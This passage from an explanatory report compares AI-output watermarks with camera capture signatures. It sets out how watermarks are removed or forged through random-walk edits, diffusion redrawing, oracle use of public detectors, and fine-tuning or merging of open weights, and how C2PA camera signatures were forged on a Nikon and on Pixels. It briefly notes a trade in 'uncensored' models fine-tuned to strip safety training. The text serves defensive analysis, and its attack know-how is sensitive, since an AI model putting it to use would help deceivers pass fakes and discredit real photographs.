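- **The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality.** The chance that a change does no harm must stay above some fixed positive number, and a long series of harmless changes must be able to lead from any good output to any other.

The attacker then takes a random walk through the set of good outputs. At each step, the attacker makes a random change and keeps it only if the quality is no lower than that of the original. After enough steps, the probability of ending at any given output hardly depends on the starting point. Since the changes do not depend on *k* either, the final output is almost unrelated to the key.

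The detector's own accuracy completes the argument. To avoid accusing innocent people, a detector may flag an output that is unrelated to the key only with some small probability ε. If δ measures how far the walk still is from forgetting its start, then

P(detector flags the final output) ≤ ε + δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the detector would catch the attacker at most 1.1% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the key or access to the detector, or to know which watermark the company uses.

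The random-walk attack cannot work on a prompt with only one good answer, such as a maths problem, because there is no other good answer to move to. Zhang and colleagues argue that the generator could not watermark such an answer either, because it needs several good outputs to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack on text from Llama 2, an open language model, marked with one of three watermarks. The average detection scores, in standard deviations above what unmarked text would produce, fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7. All three ended below 1.645, the usual cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These averages cover only successful attacks, so they may understate the damage to the text. Zhang and colleagues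 report that the attack also removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the work, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) concede that their implementation "does not work perfectly or very efficiently".

The theorem has two limits that could help defenders. It guarantees the attack's success only after enough steps, and a real picture could require many. The final output also has to be only as good as the original, not the same. This doesn't matter to someone who wants any convincing picture of a flood in a particular city, but someone who must preserve a particular face, or a picture that has already circulated, has to count resemblance as part of quality. The theorem then applies only if small changes can still lead to unmarked versions that resemble the original closely enough. Zhang and colleagues accept that a watermark might resist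 an attacker who can make only limited changes.

### Why better generators help the attacker

Both assumptions become easier to meet as AI improves. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2023 that an attacker could ask a language model to rate a text's quality, but that nothing similar worked for pictures or sound. General-purpose models now outperform specialised classifiers at spotting fake pictures, so they could plausibly judge picture quality too. Better editing software also makes it easier to change a picture without spoiling it.

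Edelman and colleagues also point out that an attacker can use a watermarked commercial model to judge quality without being hindered by its watermark. A watermark needs an output with plenty of room for variation, and a judge can answer with a single word or number, which is too short to hold one.

Zhang and colleagues take this further with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt has *N* good answers, and a user adds an arbitrary condition that only about one answer in *N* meets. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would have only one answer left, so it could not hide a watermark in its choice of answer. The models of 2023 could not follow such conditions, and the experiment is not a practical attack. But it suggests that a generator has less freedom to watermark its output the more precisely it follows users' instructions.

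### What cryptographers have proved

Cryptographers have more encouraging results on two narrower properties. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell marked outputs from unmarked ones. More precisely, for any efficient test *D*,

|P(*D* accepts a marked output) − P(*D* accepts an unmarked output)|

is too small to matter. Susser and colleagues describe text watermarks with a proof of this kind. Such a watermark can't noticeably lower the quality of the output, because any noticeable difference would itself be a test that worked. It also prevents attackers from learning the pattern by collecting marked files.

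Undetectability doesn't make a watermark hard to remove. The impossibility theorem applies to undetectable watermarks too, and an attacker can destroy a pattern without seeing it. Susser and colleagues add that the strength of a watermark depends on how much the generator's output can vary. Pictures and sound can vary a lot, ordinary prose less, and computer code less still.

The second property is unforgeability, meaning that only the holder of a private key can create the mark. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 scheme that hides a publicly checkable digital signature in generated text. Such a scheme would make AI watermarks more like capture signatures. Fitting a digital signature into a picture is difficult because a common type takes 512 bits, nearly four times what SynthID-O holds, and a single uncorrected error makes it invalid. Gowal and colleagues give publicly checkable signatures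 as a reason to want larger payloads in future.

Even if a watermark were provably unforgeable, someone could still discredit a genuine photograph by having an AI tool make a trivial change to it, because the tool would watermark the result with the real key.

### Removal in the laboratory

The largest public test of removal was a competition at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI conference. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes its two tracks, each with 300 watermarked pictures. In one, contestants knew which watermarking method the organisers had used but not its settings, and in the other they knew nothing about the method. The organisers measured how many pictures a detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate still flagged, and combined several measures of image quality into a second score.

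Ding, An and colleagues report in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the pictures while keeping visual quality high. One entry, described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), took fifth place by removing the watermark from all 150 of its test pictures with little damage. StegaStamp, the method it defeated, dates from 2020 and is robust enough to survive printing and rescanning. However, contestants could submit entries up to five times a day and see their scores, which is feedback that a deceiver without access to a detector doesn't get.

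Many of the strongest attacks use generative AI to redraw the picture. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) explains why this works when compression and cropping often don't. Ordinary damage leaves most of the original pixel information in place, and developers can train a watermark to withstand it. A diffusion model instead mixes the picture with noise and then reconstructs it. If *r* is the share of the original signal that remains, the noisy picture is

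√*r* × picture + √(1 − *r*) × noise

The strength of everything in the picture relative to the noise is proportional to *r*/(1 − *r*), which falls 81-fold as *r* goes from 0.9 to 0.1. Large shapes are strong enough to remain recognisable, but a watermark was faint to begin with, and the model is trained to remove faint irregularities as noise. The result can look faithful to the original yet contain entirely new fine detail.

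Fu, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Editing*, tested this attack on five watermarks, including StegaStamp, Adobe's TrustMark and a newer method called VINE. Afterward, decoders could often recover only 0% to 5% of the hidden messages, and the images showed little visible change. An earlier paper, *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025), reports near-zero recovery for the same three methods, but the two papers are not fully independent because both come at least partly from Xidian University. Even when a decoder fails to recover a message, it might still detect a trace of the watermark.

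Fu and colleagues also prove that the redrawn picture retains no information about the hidden message once the model has added enough noise. But that much noise would also erase the original picture, so the evidence that an attacker can remove the watermark and keep the picture comes from the experiments.

People can also remove watermarks this way by accident. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) treats everyday AI editing, such as dragging an object to a new position or changing a picture with a written instruction, as the same process of adding noise and reconstructing. Someone who touches up an AI picture with a second AI tool may erase the first tool's watermark without knowing it was there. As AI editing becomes more common, the rate *w* could therefore fall among honest users too.

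Attackers no longer need special software to remove many image protections. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, gave five ordinary image-editing models a short written instruction to clean up protected pictures. Four were freely downloadable, the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none had any information about the protection. The team tested six schemes, some of them watermarks and others meant to prevent imitation of an artist's style or manipulation of a face. The models removed a wide range of protections and did better than the specialised attacks tested alongside them. One of the watermarks they removed was PRC, which grew out of the cryptographic work on undetectability.

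Newer and larger models removed protections better, which is the most important result for comparing the two strategies. When a company improves its image editor for ordinary customers, it can also make the editor better at removing protections. Pleimling and colleagues tried to strengthen two of the schemes by designing the protection with the attack in mind, but both attempts failed. They consider VINE's approach of hiding its signal in broad, low-frequency features promising, although cropping away 0.7% of the picture destroyed the watermark in its current form.

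A commercial editor may add its own AI mark, so an attacker who uses one to remove a watermark could replace one mark with another. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer tools that add no mark.

Before these general-purpose attacks, the best-known specialised one was UnMarker, which researchers presented at a leading security conference in 2025. It disturbs the frequencies that make up a picture, and they claim it works against any watermark. *DeMark* (2026) criticises it for visibly reducing quality and taking up to five minutes per picture, and proposes an attack that needs neither a detector nor a large generative model. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes combining two kinds of watermark to withstand UnMarker. However, a defence against one known attack gives little assurance about the next, especially since the impossibility theorem does not depend on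 any particular method.

Fu, Pleimling and their colleagues tested published research schemes, not Google's SynthID. SynthID may be harder to defeat, partly because outsiders can't study its networks. Gowal and colleagues say they tested it against weak redrawing attacks and made sure it could withstand them. They don't claim it resists a determined attacker with full knowledge of it, and they write that "achieving perfect security is impossible".

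Speech watermarks have had less testing. Gowal and colleagues describe research on audio and video watermarks as sparse, though they expect most of their conclusions to carry over. The impossibility theorem also covers sound if an attacker can judge its quality and alter it without lowering that quality. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that some systems can already clone a voice from three seconds of audio. An attacker could probably use such a system to say the same words again in the same voice without the original watermark, which would be the audio equivalent of redrawing a picture. Whether the copy would convince listeners may depend on how well it reproduced the speaker's timing and emotion.

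### Forged watermarks

Putting an AI watermark on an authentic photograph could discredit the photograph. Watermarks that leave the same trace in every picture are the easiest to forge, because an attacker who isolates the trace can add it to other pictures. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) found such a trace in Tree-Ring. The rings in the starting noise produce a faint ripple in the finished picture that is nearly the same whatever the picture shows. The researchers analysed many marked pictures statistically and recovered enough of the ripple to remove or forge the watermark.

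Forging a watermark may require less than removing one. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) notes that removal attacks of this type typically need the same pictures with and without the watermark. Forgery works even with unrelated marked and unmarked pictures, which anyone can collect online. The paper also notes that Tree-Ring has few keys that a detector can reliably tell apart, which limits how much its owner could contain the damage by giving each user a separate key.

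Gowal and colleagues try to prevent this by making the watermark depend on the picture, so that a watermark copied from one image should not work in another. They also suggest storing a fingerprint of every picture the AI system generates in a database. A detector could then require both a valid watermark and a matching fingerprint. A watermark copied onto a news photograph would fail this test because the photograph would have no match in the database. But storing fingerprints is expensive, and false matches become more common as the database grows, so companies may keep fingerprints only for a limited time. It would then be harder to defend an old photograph against a false claim that it was AI-generated.

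### Why a public detector can help an attacker

An AI watermark is of little use to viewers unless someone can check for it, but a public detector also lets attackers check whether they have succeeded. Suppose each attempt to remove a watermark has an independent 30% chance of working. An attacker with a detector can make ten attempts and publish one that passes, which raises the chance of success from 30% to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Forgers can likewise adjust an authentic picture until it tests as AI-made.

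Young and colleagues call these "oracle attacks", and advise companies not to open detectors to the public without extra protection, such as several watermarks in each file or separate keys. Operators can also limit how many checks each user makes. These measures are only a partial solution, because an attacker can open several accounts, or use the detector's results to train a similar detector and practise on it privately.

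Publishing the detector's code is even riskier. An attacker can calculate which small changes would lower the score most, rather than search for them by trial and error. One version of Fu and colleagues' attack works this way and requires access to the decoder. Gowal and colleagues regard removal as particularly easy once a model is open. They warn that a public detector could also weaken private detectors from the same family, because attacks on one model often work on similar models.

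Capture signatures don't have this problem. Anyone can have the public key and the validator's code. A forger can test as many altered files as they like, but every file will fail, and the failures give no hint of how to produce a valid signature. Camera makers can therefore let viewers check files without weakening security, whereas operators of AI watermarks have to balance the two.

### Everyday damage and the cost of removal

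Defenders of watermarking reply that most people are not attackers. Fábrega and colleagues distinguish "honest robustness", the ability to survive ordinary handling, from "adversarial robustness", the ability to survive deliberate attack. A watermark can do well on the first even if it fails the second.

Google's own tests support this. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common changes to 10,000 photographs and set every detector to give 0.1% false alarms on average under the harshest versions of those changes. With changes of random strength, the SynthID-O detector found 99.98% of watermarks, and the next best method, WAM, found 90.62%. The table shows the results for the harshest version of every change.

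| Type of change | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 99.97% | 76.0% | 15–16% |
| Several changes combined | 98.1% | 56.0% | 27–28% |
| All 30 changes | 99.7% | 83.4% | 67% |

SynthID-O also added the fewest visible flaws, and StegaStamp added the most. For each method, the team collected 10,000 judgements from people looking for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures.

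These results are strong, but Google chose the 30 changes, and its team had selected and tuned such changes while developing SynthID. Competing developers may not have prepared for them in the same way. A fairer test would include changes that no developer had planned for. Even so, open methods such as PixelSeal also hold up well under JPEG compression, which is very common.

A watermark can also be worthwhile even if some people can remove it. Boaz Barak, who helped prove the impossibility theorem, says in a talk titled *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* that weak watermarks can still be useful. His paper with Zhang mentions uses such as making misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce and keeping AI-made material out of the data used to train new models.

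*DeMark* reports that UnMarker takes five minutes per picture. At that rate, one machine would need nearly a year to remove the watermarks from 100,000 pictures. The delay therefore hinders spammers more than it hinders someone preparing a single fake before an election. A carefully planned fake of that kind may do more harm than spam. Faster attacks are likely to reduce the delay for everyone.

In the earlier example, determined deceivers made 40% of the disputed AI files, and half of all the disputed AI files kept a mark. If half of these deceivers left the mark in place because removing it took too much effort, *w* would rise from 0.5 to 0.65, and the chance that an unmarked file was AI-made would fall from 0.34 to 0.26. This modest gain disappears if the deceivers switch to a generator that adds no watermark.

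Watermarks may be more dependable for measuring how much AI-made material is in circulation. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for a disease, which shows how widespread the disease is without diagnosing anyone. If a detector flags 20% of the pictures on a platform, misses 18% of watermarks and gives false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures, then the share that originally had a watermark is about (0.20 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.18 − 0.001), or 24%. Individual mistakes matter little as long as the error rates are known. But those rates have to describe the files people share, after editing and reposting, and laboratory tests may not predict them well. Susser and colleagues cite Sander and colleagues (2026), who examine how well watermark detectors are calibrated on files outside the laboratory.

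## Experiments and audits: marking open-weight generators

A company that runs a generator on its own servers controls what happens to a picture before the user receives it. With an open-weight model, users download the model's parameters, or weights, and run them with whatever code they like, so they can skip the watermark instead of having to remove it later. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an early open image model. Its code added a watermark to each finished picture, and users could stop this by disabling a single line. SynthID would have the same weakness in an open model, because its encoder also works on finished pictures. Users could avoid Tree-Ring just as easily by starting from ordinary noise.

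Developers can instead train a model so that its weights produce marked output without an extra step. Users then cannot leave the watermark out, but they can try to remove it by training the model further.

### Watermarks in image and speech models

Fernandez and colleagues' method, Stable Signature, applies to latent diffusion models. These generate a compressed version of a picture, called a latent, which a separate network, the latent decoder, turns into pixels. The watermark goes into the decoder:

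1. The developer trains an encoder and an extractor together to hide and read 48-bit messages in pictures, then discards the encoder.
2. The developer chooses one 48-bit signature for the model.
3. The developer fine-tunes the latent decoder, which means training it a little further, until the extractor can read the signature in its pictures. The training also keeps those pictures close to the original decoder's.

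The third step needs fewer than 500 images and takes about a minute on one graphics processor. To check a picture, the detector counts how many of its 48 bits match the signature. An unmarked picture should match each bit with probability ½, so its chance of matching at least 41 by luck is

Σ C(48, *j*) / 2⁴⁸, summed from *j* = 41 to 48, or about 3 in 10 million.

With a threshold set for one false alarm in a billion, the detector found 99% of unaltered pictures. It found 84% after cropping to a tenth of the picture, and 65% after cropping, brightening and JPEG compression combined.

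These tests altered the pictures, but a user who has the weights can alter the decoder. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed the watermark by fine-tuning while preserving the pictures' visual quality. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise found that watermarks in such models withstood direct attempts to evade detection but were vulnerable to fine-tuning. If a compatible decoder without the watermark is already public, some users could swap it in without training anything.

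In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe DistSeal, a newer method from Meta that can put the watermark deeper in the model. They first train a network to add a 64-bit message to latents, then train either the decoder or the generator itself to reproduce the marked results. If the generator produces marked latents, swapping the decoder should not remove the mark. On one diffusion model, the extractor read an average of 95.2% of the bits correctly after various image edits, compared with 97.8% for a similar watermark added to the pixels. When several edits were combined, the figures were 84.3% and 97.3%. These results are for the separate latent watermark, before it is trained into the model, and they don't measure how well it survives changes to the weights.

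Some image watermarks are designed to survive fine-tuning, but those in *SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help developers prove that somebody has copied their model. According to the supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025), its watermark relies on a trigger. The owner can use the trigger to test a suspected copy, but this doesn't label every picture that the copy makes for other people.

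For speech, *P2Mark* (2025) stores the watermark in the generator's parameters and lets the developer change the message before release without retraining. It performed about as well as leading audio watermarks in its own tests, but low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies, made detection fail almost completely. Phone calls also carry a limited range of frequencies, so they might damage the watermark by accident. *SOLIDO* (2025) adds a speech watermark through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra parameters instead of the whole model. Users can also fine-tune a model with LoRA using little compute, and several of the tests below use it to attack watermarks.

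### How changing the weights affects a watermark

The most detailed measurements come from text models. They are also relevant to image and audio models, which users adapt in similar ways, although the exact rates may not carry over. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) put several watermarks into Llama 2, changed the model in ways common on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and generated 100 passages after each change.

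Two of the watermarks, KGW and KTH, normally influence which word the model picks next. KGW uses a secret key to favour certain words at each step, so marked text contains unusually many of them. To put such a watermark into the weights, the developer trains the model to imitate watermarked output (distillation). A third method, GaussMark, adds secret random noise to some of the weights and later tests whether a text shows the noise's influence. The table gives the share of passages that the detector flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate.

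| Change to the model | Distilled KGW | Distilled KTH | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight (NF4) | 98% | 77% | 97% |
| Removing half the weights (Wanda) | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 29% |
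| Fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 66% |

Compression does little harm to the mark because it aims to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text does the most harm, and it requires neither the secret key nor a detector. A detector that flags 9% of marked passages and 5% of unmarked ones is nearly useless.

Merging combines the weights of two models, usually to combine their skills. If θ₀ is the original model, θ the watermarked one and α the share given to the watermarked one, a simple merge is

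αθ + (1 − α)θ₀ = θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀)

An even merge therefore halves every change that the watermark made to the weights. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026), so users may often weaken a watermark without meaning to. The team tried to prevent this by simulating a merge, with a random α, at every training step and adjusting the model until the merged version also produced watermarked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training and to 28–40% on other subjects.

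OpenStamp, a method from August 2026, changes only the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible next word. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, add a secret matrix to this layer so that the model favours certain words. The detector then computes

(1/*T*) Σ log [*p*(word | marked model) / *p*(word | original model)]

over the *T* words (strictly, word fragments) of a text. A high average suggests that the marked model wrote it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found every marked passage even after compression to 4 bits. After fine-tuning on instructions, it still found all news-style passages from a Llama model but only 70% of the model's answers to instructions. Erasing the final layer and retraining it was a poor attack, because the model still wrote very badly after 800 million words and word fragments of training.

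Another test of OpenStamp was much less favourable. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, found that 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning cut detection to 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on another. The difference may come from the training data or the detection threshold. OpenStamp also can't protect a model whose original, unmarked weights are public, because anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other and find the secret matrix.

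Other methods slow the loss too. *MarkTune* (2025) reports substantial detection after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. At a 5% false-alarm rate, *OpenMarkX* (2025) kept 70% detection after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best rival. Gloaguen and colleagues found that using far more training data to embed the watermark helped on a small model, but not enough for the watermark to survive long fine-tuning.

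Deceivers have another reason to remove a watermark from a model's weights rather than from individual pictures. One person can do the work once and share the cleaned model, which then makes unmarked files for everyone who downloads it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar trade in "uncensored" models, which someone has fine-tuned to weaken or remove their safety training.

### How many generators mark their output

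Many generators had no detectable mark to remove in early 2025. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig audited 50 widely used image generators. They chose apps and websites from top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, plus popular models and apps on Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the pictures for metadata, C2PA manifests and two kinds of watermark that have public detectors, and read each system's documentation and any available code. They counted a system as marking its output if they detected a machine-readable mark or its provider documented one.

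| Type of system | Audited | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website using a model through another company's service | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or website that does not name its model | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The count of 19 systems (38%) is generous because five marked only some of their pictures and six used only unsigned metadata, which anyone can rewrite. Without those six, 13 systems (26%) used a watermark or a signed manifest. But Rijsbosch and colleagues may have missed watermarks that companies neither disclosed nor made publicly detectable.

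The Hugging Face results show how marks can be lost when someone other than the developer runs a model. The audit included the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the models' own pages, among them three versions of Stable Diffusion, and found no marks in their images. Yet Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, watermarked pictures made with its own web tool. Other businesses that used the same developers' models also often produced unmarked pictures.

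These figures are probably out of date for commercial services. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a European Union requirement to mark AI output took effect in August 2026, and about 190 signatories of a code of practice have promised to provide detection systems. But the law doesn't require independent audits or a shared test, so these promises don't show how much output carries a working mark.

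### How good open models are

A deceiver can avoid marked services only if open models are good enough. Gloaguen and colleagues in 2025 and Scharff and colleagues in 2026 both report that open text models are close to the best closed ones. For images, the audit offers indirect evidence. Most services that used another developer's model and named it relied on Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, which both release open models. Businesses therefore considered these developers' models good enough to sell, although some may have used versions that were not open.

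A model may not need to be the best available to fool people. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time, though this overall figure doesn't compare open and closed models.

The evidence is weaker for video and voice. Zhang and colleagues' main examples of realistic video and voice cloning are OpenAI's Sora and Microsoft's VALL-E, neither of which is open-weight. Closed models may therefore still have a useful lead in some kinds of fake, such as a long video of a particular politician speaking. But if open models keep improving, that lead will only delay people who want to make such fakes to deceive others.

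### Does one good unmarked model defeat AI marking?

Gloaguen and colleagues warn that malicious users could get around every service that marks its output by switching to a good open model. I think the evidence largely supports this for deliberate deception.

Coverage among casual users is an average over the tools they use, but a deceiver can pick the suitable tool that marks the least of its output. Suppose 95% of AI pictures come from services that mark 98% of their output, and the rest come from one open model that adds no marks. Overall coverage is then 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%, but coverage among deceivers who choose the open model is zero. Persuading more companies to mark their output would raise overall coverage without changing coverage among those deceivers.

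Some deceivers are too careless to switch, as the circulated fake with a visible Sora watermark shows, and others may lack the skill to run a model themselves. But Zhang and colleagues note that compression now lets capable models run on consumer devices, without an account or a provider's usage logs. People who can't install a model can use an app that runs one for them.

Such apps also weaken the more hopeful claim that marks in default tools cover most casual use. Of the 30 apps and websites in the audit that did not use their own model, only nine marked any pictures, and only five did so consistently. Because the audit counted systems rather than pictures, coverage could still be high if most people use the large services that mark their output, but it could be much lower among people who pick an app from a search page.

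Watermarks in the weights could help, even if they can't stop determined deceivers. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that many services depend on a handful of model developers. If those developers released only watermarked weights, apps would mark their output by default, and an app maker who didn't want the mark would have to remove it. The mark would probably survive compression alone, but fine-tuning or merging the model could still destroy it by accident.

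Unmarked models also distort estimates of how much AI material is in circulation, which is the use of watermarks that Susser and colleagues favour. In the earlier example, 24% of a platform's pictures originally had a watermark. If only 80% of AI pictures start with one, the true AI share is 0.24/0.8, or 30%. If users moved to unmarked models, the estimate could fall while the true share rose.

Capture signing avoids this dependence on generators, because a person who controls every weight in a model still can't use it to compute a camera's signature. Under the formula for unmarked files, an unmarked file has a 0.34 chance of being AI-made when few cameras sign and half of AI-made files keep a mark. If all AI-made files instead come from models that don't mark their output, the chance rises to 0.51, and a missing mark no longer suggests that a file is authentic. When 90% of authentic files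 keep a signature and 1% of fakes carry a forged one, the same switch to unmarked models raises the chance from 0.83 to 0.91, so a missing mark remains strong evidence that a file is AI-made.

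## Security analyses and demonstrated forgeries of camera signatures

A capture signature is good evidence only while *f*, the share of AI-made files that carry a valid one, stays very low. Stealing a camera's key is difficult, but forgers can instead make a genuine device sign false data, or use one to photograph a screen that shows a fake. In 2025 and 2026, independent researchers got a Nikon camera and Android phones to sign AI-made pictures.

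### From the sensor to the signed file

Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every JPEG photograph that their camera app takes. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, a post on Google's blog, describe how the phones do it. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The phone starts up, and its hardware keeps a record of the software it loads.
2. The camera app asks a separate security chip, the Titan M2, to create a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the chip.
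3. The phone sends the public key to Google's certificate authority with an attestation, which is a hardware-signed report on the phone's condition.
4. If the report is satisfactory, the authority issues a certificate for the key.
5. When the user takes a photograph, the sensor sends its raw readings to the main processor, where software turns them into a JPEG.
6. The app builds the manifest and asks the chip to sign it.

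The attestation lets Google's authority check that the phone is real and started in an approved version of Android, and see how recent its security updates are. It also identifies the app that asked for the key and shows that the key was created inside the chip, but it doesn't identify the owner. Each key signs only one picture, so nobody can link two pictures by comparing their keys.

Unlike most cameras, the Pixel 10 can also time-stamp a picture offline. It has a clock that neither Android nor the user can change, and it sets this clock regularly while online. The clock then stays reliable offline until the phone is switched off.

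C2PA's conformance programme rates how well a product protects the signing process. The Pixel camera app has Assurance Level 2, the highest rating so far. To reach it, a product must provide hardware-backed, hard-to-forge evidence that its signing key is safe and that a genuine app is using it. According to Lynch and Hanna, Android is the only platform on which a mobile app can currently reach Level 2. They add that any signed claim depends on the app and the operating system being intact and up to date.

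### Why protecting the key is not enough

The security chip receives a small piece of data *d*, derived from an image's manifest, and uses the key *k* to compute the signature Sign(*k*, *d*). Because the chip doesn't examine the picture, it does the same calculation whether the manifest is for a photograph or an AI image. The signature therefore shows that a program with permission to use the key requested it, but viewers still have to trust that the program received the picture from the sensor.

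A person who controls the phone's operating system can make the signing request in the camera app's name and produce a forgery without removing the key from the chip. Android officially lets owners take such control, but the attestation shows that they have done so, and Google then refuses to issue certificates. If someone takes control by exploiting a security flaw after the phone has started normally, the attestation may still show the phone as sound.

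The connection between the sensor and the processor is a second weak point. Apple's security engineers (2026) warn that an attacker could feed false pixel data into it, and the phone would then process and sign that data like a real picture.

Phone security normally protects owners from thieves and malicious software. Capture signing also has to protect viewers from the owner, who can keep the device for months, refuse updates, and open the case. A bank's website uses similar certificates, but the bank keeps the signing key on its own servers, where customers can't reach it.

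### The Nikon Z6 III

Sometimes a forger doesn't need to take control of the device. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Eight days later the company confirmed a serious flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his first test.

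The flaw was in the camera's multiple exposure mode, which blends two pictures into one. The camera accepted an existing picture from the memory card as the first exposure, even an unsigned one from another camera. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a second Z6 III, on which he had not enabled signing. He then had the signing camera blend this picture with a black frame, taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it. The cryptography had worked correctly, but Nikon had not restricted what the camera would sign.

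In the following weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the original, without the quality loss from photographing a screen.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped photographers from installing new certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon then told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported. As a result, honest photographers also lost the proof attached to their pictures.

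Validators still accepted the forgeries after revocation because, by default, the available tools didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced a check, his forged pictures failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check automatic, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested an AI image signed by Horshack's camera, whose certificate they say Nikon revoked in November 2025. Months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Both tools were on C2PA's list of conforming products, but neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

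### The formal analysis of C2PA

Golaszewski and colleagues wanted to know whether such failures came from carelessly built products or from the standard itself. Their team, led from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), included a researcher from the US National Security Agency. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols.

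In this kind of analysis, researchers specify exactly what each participant sends and checks. They assume that an attacker can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the signatures. The team used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA), a program that finds the essentially different ways an exchange could happen under these assumptions. If the camera and the validator can finish with different values for something they should agree on, the protocol has a flaw, even if nobody has forged a signature.

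According to Golaszewski and colleagues, C2PA makes two security claims: validators should detect changes to a manifest, and to the parts of the file that the manifest protects. They add three goals that they consider essential: the camera and validator should agree on the time-stamp, all conforming validators should reach the same result, and a change anywhere in the file should be detectable. They conclude that C2PA fails on all five.

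| Weakness | Demonstration | Possible effect on a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Validators need not check for revoked certificates | Adobe's tool accepted the signed AI image from Horshack's Nikon | A fake passes as a camera photograph |
| Someone can replace a time-stamp | The team changed the date on a signed picture, and validators showed the new one without a warning | A real picture appears to come from another time |
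| Some parts of a file are unprotected | The team put a false GPS position in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and ProofMode's validator displayed it | A real picture appears to come from another place |
| Validators disagree | Different tools gave opposite verdicts on the same file, in some cases about whether AI had made it | The verdict depends on the tool |
| Credentials expire | A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 but failed a year later | A real picture loses its proof |

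The time-stamp problem comes from the order of the steps. The camera signs the claim *c*, producing a signature *s*. A time-stamp authority then signs a statement *T* that *s* existed at a certain time. Nothing in *c* or *s* refers to *T*, so anyone who has the file can remove *T* and attach a different time-stamp for the same signature.

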